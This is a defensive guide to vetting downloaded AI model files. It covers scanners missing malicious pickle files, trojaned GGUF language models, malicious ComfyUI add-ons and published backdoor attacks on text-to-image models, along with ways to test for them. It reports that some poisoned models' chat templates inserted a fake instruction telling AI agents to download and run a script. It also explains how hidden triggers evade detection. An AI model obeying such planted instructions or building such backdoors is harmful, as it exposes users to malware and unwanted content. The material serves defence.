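A scanner's warning is a good reason to leave a file alone, but it doesn't prove malice. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning scanner, notes that most existing scanners look only at a pickle's imports and often flag harmless models. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones aren't marked. JFrog sells a competing product, but the models with a hidden trojan, described below, support its claim that some malicious models aren't marked.

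The same caution applies to the largest published figure. Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), according to The Next Web (2026). The count includes both real attacks and code that merely looked odd.

A clean pickle scan also means less for some file formats than for others. Civitai's example record shows "Success" for a safetensors checkpoint, which contains no pickle instructions. For a .ckpt file, "Success" means that the scanner checked the file's pickle instructions and recognised none as dangerous.

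Arc en Ciel, a smaller hub for image models, has a stricter policy. Arc en Ciel's *Trust* says the site keeps .ckpt, .pt and .pth files out of normal download, even if they pass ClamAV and load without trouble in a restricted version of PyTorch's loader. Users therefore don't have to interpret a warning, but some older models are unavailable.

### How malicious pickles got past the scanners

Hugging Face's import check uses an open-source tool called Picklescan, which compares a file's imports with a list of dangerous functions. The security company ReversingLabs reports that researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but weren't on the list. Adding them to the list solves the problem only until somebody finds more, since Python's libraries contain many other candidates.

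In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub hadn't flagged. Their pickles were broken partway through. Python carries out a pickle's instructions in order, so the harmful ones ran before it reached the broken part. Picklescan couldn't analyse the damaged files properly, and a screenshot described in heise online's *Hugging Face* shows that Protect AI and ClamAV reported no problem either. Picklescan's developers later changed it to report dangerous instructions in broken files too.

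A more lasting remedy is to allow only the few functions that a weights file legitimately needs. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) presents a scanner that does this. In the company's test, it caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the safe ones. At that rate, a hub with 10,000 harmless pickles would get about 100 false alarms, which seems acceptable because the uploader can usually supply a safetensors copy.

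Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function has applied a similar rule by default, using a "weights only" mode that refuses imports outside a short list. Older programs can still turn this mode off with a setting, as the software vendor aisbom points out, and someone using a ready-made image program may not know whether it does. Turning the mode on in versions before 2.6 isn't enough, because they had a flaw that let a specially made file run code anyway.

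Restricted loading and scanning work best together. A scanner only reads the pickle, so a threat it misses does no harm until somebody loads the file. A restricted loader runs the instructions it permits, so a mistake in its rules puts the computer at risk immediately.

### Two cases from 2026

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository called "test-lora-weights" that an automated scan of recent uploads found. It contained two files, lora_weights.bin and pytorch_lora_weights.bin. The second has the standard name that Hugging Face's image-generation library gives to a LoRA adapter in pickle format.

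When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, the files ran system commands that identified the user and the computer, read the system's list of accounts, and collected environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords for online services. The computer also opened encrypted connections to four outside addresses, but Ali doesn't establish what those connections carried. The repository's name suggests a test or a demonstration, but anyone who loaded the files in the unsafe mode would have run the same commands.

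Hugging Face's scan had already flagged the repository as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026, but the files were still public, and the warning was the only safeguard against downloading them.

In the second case, the five malicious models from Düzgün's November 2026 search of Hugging Face, published on the site Malspark, were all language models in GGUF, a format used mostly for compressed models on home computers. Two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, had the Windows trojan attached after the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alarm. In one of the two files, compression had removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program.

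The trojan started only if the user copied and ran a command that the model printed. Loading the files didn't start it. The model printed the command because of an altered chat template, the small program that wraps each prompt. Once running, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. In the other three models, the words "What is" caused the template to insert a fake instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

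According to KIberblick, all five repositories were offline by 29 November. However, it used the SHA-256 hash of one of the files to find it on another site, Ollama, where the page showed 173 downloads.

People also share compressed versions of large image generators such as Flux as GGUF files, so it matters which parts of this attack could carry over:

- **Hidden bytes after the weights** could. The layout of a GGUF file is the same for images and text, and the programs that Düzgün describes read only the positions listed in the header. But the bytes would stay inactive until something else extracted and ran them.
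- **The altered chat template** could not, at least in the denoising network. An image program doesn't hold a conversation with that network, and the output is a picture, so there is no answer in which to print a command.
- **A separate text encoder** is a borderline case. Some newer generators use a complete language model to read the prompt, and people may download it as its own GGUF file. Image software normally takes only vectors from it, but the template could take effect if somebody opened the same file in a chat program.

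Users can check a GGUF image model for hidden bytes by calculating from the header where the last matrix ends and comparing that with the file's size. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, does this without running anything and can write a clean copy with the same weights. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and advised reading its code first because it was only two days old.

### Code that comes with the model

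A repository can hold a safe weights file next to a dangerous script. In the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found, running loader.py downloaded a program that stole passwords.

Some libraries can run such scripts automatically. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model, published on 24 November 2026, whose configuration file pointed to Python files that stole credentials. These files ran if the user loaded the model with the trust_remote_code setting. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained code but no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, apparently before the attacker received anyone else's data.

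For image generation, the more common risk is an add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program in which users generate images by connecting boxes called nodes. Add-on nodes are Python files that ComfyUI loads when it starts, as Snyk's *Hacking ComfyUI through custom nodes* explains. People share their node layouts, called workflows, and one that comes with an adapter may require nodes the user doesn't have. Installing those nodes means running a stranger's code, even if the adapter itself is safe.

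Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* documents one such case. Between 17 and 19 October 2025, the user lonemilk uploaded two node packs, named as image upscalers, to the Comfy Registry, the official catalogue. An automated scanner flagged suspicious code on 21 October, a maintainer confirmed that it was malware, and the registry banned both packs that evening. By then they had 790 downloads. A reader commented under the report that one of the packs still appeared to be installable.

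Nine months earlier, Comfy Org's *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) had announced registry restrictions on add-ons that install further software or disguise their code. Such rules shorten the time malware stays available, but a few days were enough for hundreds of downloads.

An add-on with an honest author can also let attackers in. In 2024, hackers claimed to have taken over the account behind an existing add-on, ComfyUI_LLMVISION, according to 404 Media's *Hackers target AI users with malicious Stable Diffusion tool on GitHub*. In November 2026, security agencies warned that versions of ComfyUI-Easy-Use up to 1.4.1 could let outsiders run programs without logging in, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026).

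Such flaws matter most when a ComfyUI server is reachable from the internet. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* counted over 1,000 exposed servers that required no login. Attackers searched for these servers automatically and installed malicious nodes where they found no existing weakness to exploit.

### A safe loading procedure

1. Choose the safetensors version if there is one, and download only that file.
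2. Read the hub's scan results. Wait if a scan is pending, and leave the file alone if there is a warning.
3. If only a pickle exists, ask the uploader for a safetensors copy or look for another model.
4. If there is no alternative, scan the pickle with a tool that permits only known functions. Then load it in an up-to-date PyTorch with "weights only" on, using an isolated machine that has no passwords or network access.
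5. Save the weights as safetensors, record the hashes of both files, and use only the new copy from then on.
6. Don't run scripts from the repository or turn on trust_remote_code without reading the code. Install only the add-on nodes you need, and keep ComfyUI off the open internet.

The isolated machine in step 4 limits damage, but running a pickle there without incident doesn't prove that it is harmless, because malware can recognise a test environment and do nothing. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware from the fake OpenAI repository checked whether it was running in a virtual machine or under a researcher's tools.

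Even a file that passes every step can contain a backdoor, because a backdoor in an image model consists of ordinary numbers. For example, a harmless sports-car adapter and one that draws a cat for "cool car" can have the same rank, file size and header, and differ only in the values of their weights. A malware scanner doesn't calculate what pictures those values produce. Converting a backdoored .ckpt to safetensors removes any code but copies every weight, so the backdoor remains.

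## Checking textual-inversion embeddings and full checkpoints

Once a file has loaded safely, the next step is to find out what images it produces. Embeddings and DreamBooth fine-tunes are a good place to start because both use personalization, which ties a phrase to a few pictures.

### A phrase paired with the wrong pictures

Someone training on photographs of their dog might use the phrase "[V] dog", where [V] stands for a made-up word. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the procedure works just as well if the pictures don't match the phrase. If the photographs show a pink backpack, "[V] dog" becomes a trigger that produces the backpack, which is the backdoor's target.

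The two methods store this link in different places. Textual inversion stores it in the vector of a new entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. If a prompt doesn't contain that entry, the vector isn't used, and the base model generates the same picture it would have without it.

DreamBooth uses tokens already in the tokenizer's vocabulary and retrains the denoising network. The text encoder turns "[V] dog" into the same vectors as before, so the network has to learn a new response to them. Some of these vectors also occur in prompts about ordinary dogs, so training pushes the network to associate them with both the target and ordinary dogs. Huang and colleagues found that the trigger sometimes produced the target and sometimes just a dog.

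A new entry can also consist of familiar words. In one test, Huang and colleagues made "beautiful car" a single entry that produced a particular dog. The words "beautiful" and "car" still worked normally on their own.

### What the experiment measured

Huang and colleagues made each backdoor with four to six pictures of one object, then generated 100 images with the trigger in the prompt. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to classify each image as closer to what the trigger phrase named or to the target. For instance, if "[V] car" was meant to produce a clock, the two options were a car and a clock.

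The main test combined two triggers with five targets: a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl of berries and a dog. The attack success rate was 99 to 100% with textual inversion and 44 to 100% with DreamBooth. With 15 targets, textual inversion still averaged 99.3%, with a low of 93%. DreamBooth was less reliable, but its results in the same test still average about 92%.

Classifying each image as either a clock or a car is a lenient test. It can't distinguish the attacker's clock from any other clock, and it assigns one of the two labels even when the image shows neither.

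The targets for which results were counted were all everyday objects. Huang and colleagues cite explicit content as a reason to worry about such backdoors, but they didn't test it, so how reliably the method would work with explicit targets is unknown. The closest they came to a sensitive target was an illustration in which a common phrase produced a well-known politician's face.

### What plain prompts reveal

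Huang and colleagues also checked whether the backdoored models could still generate ordinary objects. They made ten models with each method and requested 100 pictures of each of seven objects, with no trigger in the prompt. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested object. The averages exclude models whose target was that object.

| Object in the prompt | Clean model | Textual inversion, average | DreamBooth, average |
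|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Bowl | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

Anyone who prompted one of these DreamBooth models for a fridge would soon notice a problem. The textual-inversion backdoors passed the same test almost perfectly, so normal pictures from plain prompts are weak evidence that an embedding is clean.

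A handful of pictures is not enough to reveal the damage reliably. The paper's samples from one DreamBooth model show normal cars and dogs, even though plain prompts for a car succeeded only 21% of the time on average.

The damage was also milder when Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *EvilEdit*. They generated images from 10,000 ordinary captions and calculated the FID, a measure of image quality in which lower is better. The FID was 16.16 for the clean model and 21.06 for the DreamBooth model, which is clearly worse but not the near-total failure that Huang and colleagues found for fridges and backpacks.

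DreamBooth models without a backdoor can fail in the same way, because somebody who trains too long on six pictures of a dog may get that dog whatever the prompt. Poor results on plain prompts are a good reason to reject a file, but they don't prove that it has a backdoor. A file that gives good results may still have one, since a more careful attacker could do less damage to the model's normal output.

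### What a bare embedding can do

An embedding acts only when its word is in the prompt, so the person vetting it needs to know which word activates it in their software. In ComfyUI, users type "embedding:" followed by the file's name. In AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, the file's name is enough. Hugging Face's Diffusers library can take the word from inside the file, unless the user supplies a different one.

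An embedding that responds to an everyday word could change pictures whenever the user types that word, whereas a name like "zx-inkstyle-04" is unlikely to appear in a prompt by accident. The vector alone can't connect an embedding to a trigger like "beautiful car". The connection could be a changed tokenizer, a complete pipeline that includes one, or the name under which the program loads the embedding. Users can remove the last possibility by renaming the file or by choosing the word themselves in Diffusers.

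Because these conventions vary between programs and versions, a direct test is more dependable:

1. Write several prompts that don't contain the embedding's word.
2. Generate a picture from each with the embedding installed, and note the seeds.
3. Remove the embedding, restart the program and repeat with the same seeds and settings.

The two sets of pictures should be practically identical. If they aren't, the program has connected the vector to something else in the prompts.

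A complete pipeline usually comes as a folder with its own tokenizer files, which need a separate check. If the base model is known, a short program can compare the folder's token list with the official one, which has 49,408 entries for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Huang and colleagues doubt that a victim could find a new entry among tens of thousands of tokens, but that seems too pessimistic when this comparison is possible. A new entry normally also needs an extra row in the text encoder's table of vectors, which is visible in the header of a safetensors file. Honest makers add entries too, but each one gives the tester an exact phrase to try.

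### Embeddings that react to a second word

Testing an embedding's word by itself isn't enough. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, made embeddings that behaved normally unless the prompt also contained particular ordinary words. They wanted to prevent misuse, such as strangers using a published embedding of the Eiffel Tower to make fake news pictures of the tower on fire. Prompts that combined their embedding with "on fire" produced a red teapot, while prompts for paintings or app icons of the tower still worked.

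This is possible without changing the network because the text encoder is sensitive to context. Training searches for a vector that produces the tower in most word combinations and the teapot in one. The activation word normally produces the tower, and the trigger, "on fire", works only when used with that word.

Wu and colleagues tested four kinds of misuse: deception, sexual images, illegal activity and shocking content. People inspected the pictures and found that 99 to 100% failed to show the forbidden scene with the censoring embeddings, compared with 2 to 23% with ordinary embeddings. A harmless picture counted as a success even without the teapot, so these figures aren't quite attack success rates. The word "fire" alone blocked the scene 99.5% of the time, and the order of the words made little difference.

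Adding random noise to the vector didn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Wu and colleagues tried increasing amounts, but the protection rate never fell below about 93%, and larger amounts spoiled the pictures of the tower.

The method has clear limits as censorship. It blocks only the words the publisher lists, so a user can try synonyms, and anyone with photographs of the tower can train an uncensored embedding. A single vector also has limited capacity. When Wu and colleagues gave one embedding three triggers with three targets, some targets merged, and an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out shaped like the teapot.

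A malicious publisher could use the same technique, because the target doesn't have to be harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test malicious uses, and the base model would have to be able to draw the target. Still, an embedding needs testing with other words, especially those its users are likely to add, such as words for clothing, places and moods, to see whether the subject suddenly changes. If adding "on fire" turns a tower into a teapot, the uploader may have a good reason, but the file's page should mention it, and a change to a brand's logo would be harder to explain.

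Many popular embeddings are meant for the negative prompt, where users list what they don't want in the image. Testers should try these embeddings in both the positive and negative prompts, because the effects may differ.

### Checkpoints with a retrained denoising network

An attacker can change much more in a full checkpoint than in an embedding. Three attacks published between 2022 and 2024 change different parts of the checkpoint and leave different evidence.

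Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, retrained the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their attack, BadT2I, taught the network to respond differently when the prompt contained a trigger, while a clean copy of the network served as the model for how it should answer everything else. They tried three kinds of target:

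- **A patch:** a fixed small image appeared in the upper left corner of the picture. The highest attack success rate was 98.8%.
- **An object:** a dog became a cat, or a motorbike became a bicycle. The highest rate was 73%.
- **A style:** the picture turned into a black-and-white photograph, a watercolour or an oil painting. The highest rate was 75.7%.

Pornographic and offensive output was again a stated motive that the experiments didn't test.

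The backdoors were hard to detect with ordinary prompts. The clean model had an FID of 12.97, and the backdoored ones ranged from 12.75 to 13.44. The object backdoor also affected words that never appeared in the training captions. With the trigger present, for example, "puppy" produced a kitten. A tester who finds one suspicious change should therefore try related words too.

The main trigger was a zero-width space, which is an invisible character. People who type their own test prompts will never enter it by accident, but a prompt copied from a web page can contain it. Software that shows or strips invisible characters will reveal or remove this particular trigger. To test for it, a reviewer can generate images from the same prompts and seeds with and without the character.

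Zhai and colleagues also tried the visible phrase "I love diffusion". In their first version, parts of the phrase also triggered the backdoor, so it activated by accident more often and would have been easier to notice. In a later version, the backdoor activated only when the complete phrase came at the start of the prompt. A suspected phrase therefore needs testing at the start of a prompt as well as in the middle.

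### Checkpoints with an altered text encoder

In the earliest of the three attacks, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022, *Rickrolling the Artist*) altered the text encoder but not the denoising network. When a prompt contained the trigger, the encoder produced the vectors of a different prompt, and the denoising network drew what those vectors described. In their example, replacing one Latin "o" with the Cyrillic letter in a prompt for boats on a lake produced an image of the singer Rick Astley. Emojis, acronyms and whole words could also serve as triggers.

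One version of the attack replaced the whole description, and another only added an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger, and the encoder still handled ordinary text nearly as well as before. They measured how close the vectors and pictures came to the intended ones rather than reporting an attack success rate, because they considered the effect too qualitative for one number. Some attempts partly failed because pieces of the original prompt were still visible or more than one letter had to be changed.

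They chose inoffensive targets but warn about pornography and violence. They also used the method as a safeguard, linking words associated with nudity to an empty description. As with Wu's embeddings, this worked only for the chosen words, so a phrase such as "taking a shower" could still produce nudity.

An altered encoder is comparatively easy to check because the tester can run it without generating images. The tester gives the official encoder and the suspicious one the same prompts and uses a program to compare the vectors, then repeats the test with look-alike letters and emojis swapped into the prompts. In the first version of the attack, the altered encoder treats every prompt containing the trigger as the same hidden description, so very different prompts produce almost the same vectors. A tester can therefore recognise the backdoor without knowing the description, but still has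 to find the trigger, which could be any word.

Replacing the text encoder with the official one completely removes the backdoor that Struppek and colleagues built, because they changed only the encoder. In SDXL, both text encoders would need replacing. If a checkpoint's maker retrained the encoder for legitimate reasons, the model may follow prompts less well after the swap. If a strange picture disappears after the swap, its cause was in the encoder, and if it remains, the tester should look at the denoising network.

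### Checkpoints with directly edited weights

EvilEdit, the attack by Wang and colleagues, involves no training pictures and no training. It calculates new values for the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. If W is one of the original matrices and W* the edited one, the edit makes

‖W*c_trigger − Wc_target‖²

small, where c_trigger and c_target are the text encoder's vectors for the two phrases. The edited matrix then gives nearly the same output for the trigger as the original gave for the target, so the rest of the network receives the wrong information and draws the wrong thing. A second condition keeps W* close to W, which protects other prompts. *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of the same kind, describes the mechanism in these terms too.

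In the main test, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra in all 1,000 pictures. The edit also protected the words "beautiful" and "cat", so neither word alone set off the backdoor. The FID rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. With five backdoors in one model, the attack success rate was still 99.5%. Wang and colleagues used a gun as the target in some illustrations, but they didn't measure a success rate for explicit or violent images.

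The edit changed about 19.2 million weights, or 2.2% of the denoising network. That matches the combined size of the 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention layers. A benign full fine-tune normally changes nearly every matrix at least slightly, so a checkpoint that differs from its base model only in those 32 is suspicious. A program can detect this by subtracting one file's weights from the other's.

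The structure of the differences can also reveal the edit. If the edit treats the trigger as one vector, W* − W has rank one, so it responds to a single direction, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The tester can also multiply the difference by the vectors for particular phrases. For this backdoor, "beautiful cat" would give a much larger result than "beautiful" or "cat".

This check can mislead in two ways. Wang and colleagues adapted their method from legitimate tools that change or remove concepts in image models, so a legitimate edit can leave a similar pattern. The subtraction also works only with the checkpoint's immediate parent. If an attacker edits somebody else's fine-tune but names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base, the attacker's small change is hidden among millions of harmless ones. It therefore helps to trace the immediate parent instead of stopping at the base model.

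### What happened when another team repeated the attacks

Each attack's published success rates come from its inventors, so independent replications are valuable. Wang and colleagues ran their own "beautiful cat" test on three earlier attacks, using the public code for each.

| Attack | Part changed | Result in its own paper | Result in Wang and colleagues' test | FID (clean model: 16.16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
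| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | No success rate | 98.4% | 17.11 |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | 65.8% and 73% for objects | 47.5% | 16.52 |
| DreamBooth backdoor | Denoising network | 44–100% | 69.8% | 21.06 |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices | 100% | 100% (same test) | 16.29 |

BadT2I did noticeably worse than in its own paper, but the trigger, the target and the method of judging were all different. Wang and colleagues also had an interest in their own attack scoring higher. Huang and colleagues give a third figure for BadT2I, 69.4%, but it is exactly the average of BadT2I's two published object results, so it probably doesn't come from a new test.

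Even the lowest of these rates, 47.5%, would matter to a user, since the backdoor would produce an unwanted picture in about half of attempts. One clean picture also isn't enough for a tester to clear a suspected phrase. At that rate, the chance of four clean pictures in a row would still be about 8% (0.525⁴).

The effort an attack requires offers little reassurance either. EvilEdit took Wang and colleagues one second, and altering the text encoder took them 64 seconds. *STEDiff* describes backdoor attacks on image generators as still challenging because fine-tuning typically takes a lot of time and memory, which is true of BadT2I, which took Wang and colleagues about 12 hours.

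### Backdoors that survive further training

People often fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint on their own pictures, but a backdoor can survive this. Zhai and colleagues found that their patch still appeared after 10,000 further training steps on clean data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an EvilEdit model on captioned Pokémon pictures, and the trigger still worked most of the time. They report the remaining success rate as up to 90% in one place and up to 80% in another.

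Further training did remove the patch when captions containing the trigger were paired with normal pictures. The trigger had to be in the same position as in the original attack, because random positions weakened the backdoor more slowly. This repair therefore requires already knowing the trigger and where in the prompt it works.

Newer attacks may make the trigger harder to find. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also alters cross-attention, but uses a meaning as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. A list of exact words is less useful for detecting such a backdoor than prompts that express the same idea in several ways.

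## Checking a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter has far fewer weights than a checkpoint, and a backdoor has to fit into them without spoiling the adapter's advertised function, such as drawing sports cars or imitating oil paintings. Two attacks from 2026 achieve this. MasqLoRA (Lyu et al., CVPR 2026) makes a phrase such as "cool car" produce a different subject. PoisonLoRA (Chen et al., CCS 2026) makes either an everyday word produce a logo or a link, or a secret string produce explicit content.

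### Why "cool car" is hard to separate from "car"

The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors because the phrases have similar meanings. This helps honest makers, since an adapter trained on pictures labelled "car" also works for "red car" or "parked car". An attacker who wants one phrase to produce a sports car and the other a cat has to overcome this similarity.

An adapter changes a layer's output by αBAz, where z is the text vector. For two phrases with vectors z₁ and z₂, the changes differ by αBA(z₁ − z₂). Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, so they point in nearly the same direction. Then z₁ − z₂ has length √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32. To make the two changes differ by 1, the adapter has to amplify this difference by a factor of about three. The difference mostly represents "cool", so the same amplification could also disturb prompts for a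 cool jacket or a cool kitchen.

Lyu and colleagues call this problem semantic conflict. When they trained an ordinary adapter on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples, the car and cat pictures pulled the weights in different directions. The trigger then worked in only 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

They blame the adapter's low rank, which they compare to a filter that passes gradual changes and blocks sharp ones. That explanation seems incomplete. Even a rank-one change can respond strongly to one direction and ignore others, and the EvilEdit attack on checkpoints separated "beautiful cat" from "cat" by calculating the weights directly. A small adapter probably has room for a backdoor, though the right weights are hard to find by training on pictures, so a low rank is no reason to trust a file.

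### How MasqLoRA redirects a phrase

MasqLoRA avoids the conflict by altering the text encoder so that the trigger's vector moves close to the vector for "cat" and away from the one for "car". The denoising network then receives almost the same input as it would for a cat, which it can already draw.

With this change, the attack success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. These are averages over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 trigger images for each. The adapter still generated cars when the prompt didn't contain the trigger. It scored 31.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for how well pictures match their prompts, compared with 32.4 for a harmless adapter, a difference few users would notice.

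The Rickrolling attack, which the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) also covers, redirected prompts in a checkpoint's text encoder before MasqLoRA existed. MasqLoRA redirects prompts using a natural phrase as the trigger, and it does so from a small adapter file that also has a legitimate function.

MasqLoRA depends on the text encoder, so a tester can check the header of a safetensors file to see whether an adapter contains text-encoder matrices. If it doesn't, it can't redirect a phrase in this way, though it could still carry a backdoor in the denoising network. If it does, some programs, such as ComfyUI with its standard LoRA loader, let the tester set the strength of the two parts separately. The tester can then set the text-encoder strength to zero and repeat a suspicious prompt with the same seed. If "cool car" now produces a car instead of a cat,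 the backdoor needed the text-encoder part. If it still produces a cat, the adapter may still be backdoored, because MasqLoRA also changes the denoising network. Lyu and colleagues didn't test setting the text-encoder strength to zero.

The redirected phrase is also visible in the vectors. Those for "car" and "cool car" stay close together in the base model and in a harmless adapter, but their similarity drops steeply in the backdoored adapter. A harmless adapter can shift words too, but Lyu and colleagues found only slight shifts in theirs.

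When Lyu and colleagues redirected the trigger too strongly towards its target, plain prompts for a car also started to produce cats. A badly made backdoor of this kind may therefore be detectable without the trigger. Lyu and colleagues didn't publish how often the finished attack activates by accident, so it is unclear how often a well-made backdoor would show up this way.

### When the trigger is a phrase that everybody types

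A cat in place of a car is harmless, but Lyu and colleagues also hid explicit and disturbing content in adapters for six styles: cyberpunk, ink and wash, impressionism, oil painting, pixel art and a flat, two-dimensional style. The trigger was "high-quality". The table gives the average, lowest and highest success rates across the six styles for each kind of target.

| Target | Average | Lowest style | Highest style |
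|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Violence | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Horror | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Gore | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Deformity | 81% | 78% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 82% | 79% | 84% |

The differences between rows are too small to mean much, especially since a picture can fit more than one category. The attack worked on every style and category. These rates are well below the 99.8% for cats, dogs and planes, but about four out of five pictures still showed the hidden content.

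This version matters most to ordinary users because they can set it off without knowing the trigger. Many people add "high quality" or "best quality" to every prompt, and some programs add such phrases by default. Someone who downloads an ink-and-wash adapter to illustrate a children's story could get a gory picture on the first attempt. If a developer has built the adapter into a public app, the app's users may get such a picture without knowing that the app uses an adapter.

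Close variants of the phrase may also activate the backdoor. Liu and Zhang tested words near a trigger in the text encoder's space, including related word forms and fragments of the trigger, and found that most could also produce the target. They didn't list results for "best quality" or "highly detailed", so a tester can try several quality phrases rather than guess which ones activate a "high-quality" backdoor.

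A backdoor that produces gore is also hard to hide if everybody types its trigger. If the success rate is around 80%, the first few downloaders will see the gore, and some will complain. The uploader can keep the phrase out of the preview pictures but not out of other people's prompts. An attacker with an explicit target therefore has to choose between reaching many people briefly and staying hidden. With a less conspicuous target, such as a brand's logo, it is easier to reach many people and stay hidden, because users may think the logo is an accident.

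Lyu and colleagues also report that adding the backdoor did not noticeably worsen the styles. This is harder to assess because they give figures for the six styles without matching figures for clean adapters.

### Everyday words and secret keys

Chen and colleagues describe two versions of their attack, which differ in who triggers it. In **concept hijacking**, ordinary users trigger it by typing a word they would normally use, and the model generates something the attacker wants them to see. In **task injection**, someone with a secret key uses it to generate content that a hub forbids.

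For concept hijacking, Chen's team trained a new adapter to imitate a popular one and to connect an everyday word with a logo ("sportswear") or a web address ("sexy"). The new adapter resembles the popular one because it learned from that adapter's pictures. The team also trained it to tolerate small changes in the surrounding weights, so that it would keep working on other checkpoints.

Task injection uses no pictures. It recalculates the key and value matrices of an existing adapter, much as EvilEdit does in a checkpoint, so that the secret string acts like an explicit word while other prompts should work as before. The altered adapter can only produce content that the base model and the original adapter could already draw, so it would be more limited on a base model that can't draw gore. The calculation took 17 seconds, while concept hijacking took 17 to 25 minutes and training a harmless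 adapter took about five minutes.

Each row below covers five popular adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and each success rate is based on 500 images. The ranges run from the worst adapter to the best.

| Target | Trigger | Success with the activation word | Success without it | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | Everyday word | 86–98% | 11–89% | 0–2% |
| Brand logo | Everyday word | 91–96% | 91–94% | 0–6% |
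| Sexual content | Secret key | 48–97% | 85–99% | 0–6% |
| Bloody content | Secret key | 28–99% | 90–100% | 0% |

The activation word made the phishing link appear much more reliably, but in several adapters it made the secret key less likely to produce bloody content. In one adapter that draws black-and-white line art, bloody content appeared in 98% of images with the key alone and 28% with the activation word added. Blood may be harder to draw or recognise in black and white. Whatever the cause, a tester should try a suspected trigger both with and without the activation word.

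All the accidental activation rates in these tests are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from 50 pictures. If none of 50 pictures shows the target, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Some of the published rates are negative, as low as −4%, because the clean adapter happened to produce the target more often than the backdoored one. Differences of a few points could therefore be due to chance.

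In some settings, the logo also appeared without its trigger more often than these rates would indicate. When Chen's team ran the adapter on Civitai's generation service, the accidental activation rate was 8 to 24%, depending on the sampler, the user-selected rule for removing noise at each step. On LibLib it was 12 to 27%. The phishing link never appeared without its trigger in the same tests. The paper describes accidental activation as close to zero, which is accurate for the phishing link but not for the logo.

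Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could dismiss a leaked logo as a random product of the generator. The unmodified checkpoint, with no adapter loaded, did draw the brand's logo in 13.8% of "sportswear" images, and clean adapters drew it in 4.4 to 11%. One image can't settle whether the logo is random, but a logo rate of 90% with the suspected adapter against 10% with a clean one would.

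A practical weakness of the phishing link is that nobody can click it, because it is part of a picture. A victim has to believe that it belongs there and then type it in, or scan a code if the attacker uses one. Chen and colleagues imagine gamers seeing an offer of free in-game currency and architects seeing an offer of better textures. These lures are plausible, but the success rate measures only how often the address appeared, and the experiments didn't test whether anyone would visit it.

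### Who judged the pictures

Both teams relied mainly on a language model to judge the pictures. Lyu's team mentions no human check. Chen's team had people re-examine the rejected pictures carefully but only skim the accepted ones, which corrects missed targets more reliably than false alarms and so tends to raise the success rate. The effect is probably small, because the language model wrongly found a target in at most 2% of cases when the team compared it with human labels.

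The paper is less clear about which program judged the explicit images. Its main text names GPT-4o, but an appendix names a nudity detector for the sexual images and an image-captioning model for the bloody ones. The discrepancy matters for the sexual images because the automatic judge missed the most there. None of this could explain the gap between plain poisoning at 5% and MasqLoRA at 99.8%, but it is a good reason not to rank the two attacks.

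### What a secret key means for everyone else

A backdoor with a secret key mainly benefits the person who holds the key. In the main tests, the version trained to produce bloody images never produced them without the key. The key holder gains little from a backdoor on their own computer, because anyone can openly download a model made for explicit images. It is useful mostly on services that block such models, because the adapter looks acceptable and the key contains no forbidden word for a prompt filter to catch. A filter that checks the finished image might still catch it.

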